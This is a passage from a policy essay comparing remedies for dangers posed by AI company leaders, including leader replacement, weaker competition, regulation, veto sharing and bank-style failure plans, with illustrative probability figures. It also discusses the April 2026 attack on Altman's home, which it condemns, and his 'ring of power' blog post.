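The remedies people want depend on where they think the danger comes from. Those who distrust a leader's judgement want a better leader, or at least a board that knows the truth and can act on it. Those who fear a leader's success want more people to have a veto. Those who take the structural view want, above all, to change the conditions in which every leader competes.

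Earlier invented numbers allow a rough comparison. Suppose again that one of the five leaders has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster and the other four have 10 percent each, all independently:

| Remedy | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| An ordinary successor replaces the reckless leader | 41% |
| Weaker competition halves every leader's chance | 39% |
| An independent regulator stops four in five dangerous steps | 17% |

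Even if one of the five leaders is far more reckless than the rest, measures that cover everyone can reduce the risk more than replacing that person. For the regulator to do so, it would have to stop more than about 47 percent of dangerous steps. If all five leaders were ordinary, replacing one with another ordinary leader would not reduce the risk, but the other two remedies still would.

Replacing a leader is also hardest where one person has the most control. A worried director at OpenAI or Anthropic could try to assemble a majority, but a director at SpaceX or Meta would need the leader's consent. That would change only if Musk and Zuckerberg gave up votes voluntarily or a legislature limited shares with extra votes at companies that build dangerous technology.

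Sharing power can mean letting more people block a dangerous step or letting more people take one. Brookings' commentary suggests that staff could elect a director or advise executives through a works council, which would add people who can object. Publishing a model for anyone to download increases the number of people who could do something dangerous with it. Vetoes can also block good decisions. If five people must approve a good decision and each independently approves it 90 percent of the time, it goes ahead only 59 percent of the time. That is reasonable when the aim is to prevent an irreversible mistake, but harder to justify for something like an urgent security repair.

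There is more agreement on rules that bind every company than the dispute over the June order suggests. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the restriction. Such a law would restrain a reckless chief executive without giving a president unlimited discretion. It would be less useful against a president who controlled Congress and ignored the courts.

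A veto doesn't keep a company solvent, so people who mainly fear a leader's failure need a different safeguard. Large American banks must give regulators plans for handling their own failure in an orderly way. AI companies could prepare similar plans that name a successor and settle who would guard the models, pay the safety staff and approve a buyer. These plans would make any one leader less important and might weaken a chief executive's argument that the government must rescue the company.

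### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home. AI safety groups condemned the attack, including people who think his company is endangering everyone alive.

Violence against Altman or any other AI leader is wrong, and none of the views in this debate supports it. People who think a leader is dangerous want directors, courts, voters or legislators to limit that leader's power by lawful means. On the structural view, harming one person would not reduce the danger, since a successor would run the same company in the same race. An attack also frightens families and employees, and gives leaders a reason to withdraw from the public scrutiny that critics want.

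In the blog post he wrote afterwards, Altman wrote that the desire to be the one who controls AGI makes people do crazy things. He compared it to the "ring of power" in J.R.R. Tolkien's novels, which corrupts those who want it, and proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. He and his critics largely agree about the temptation. But OpenAI still decides what it shares, with whom and when, so wide access to its products would not by itself give anyone else the power to stop it.
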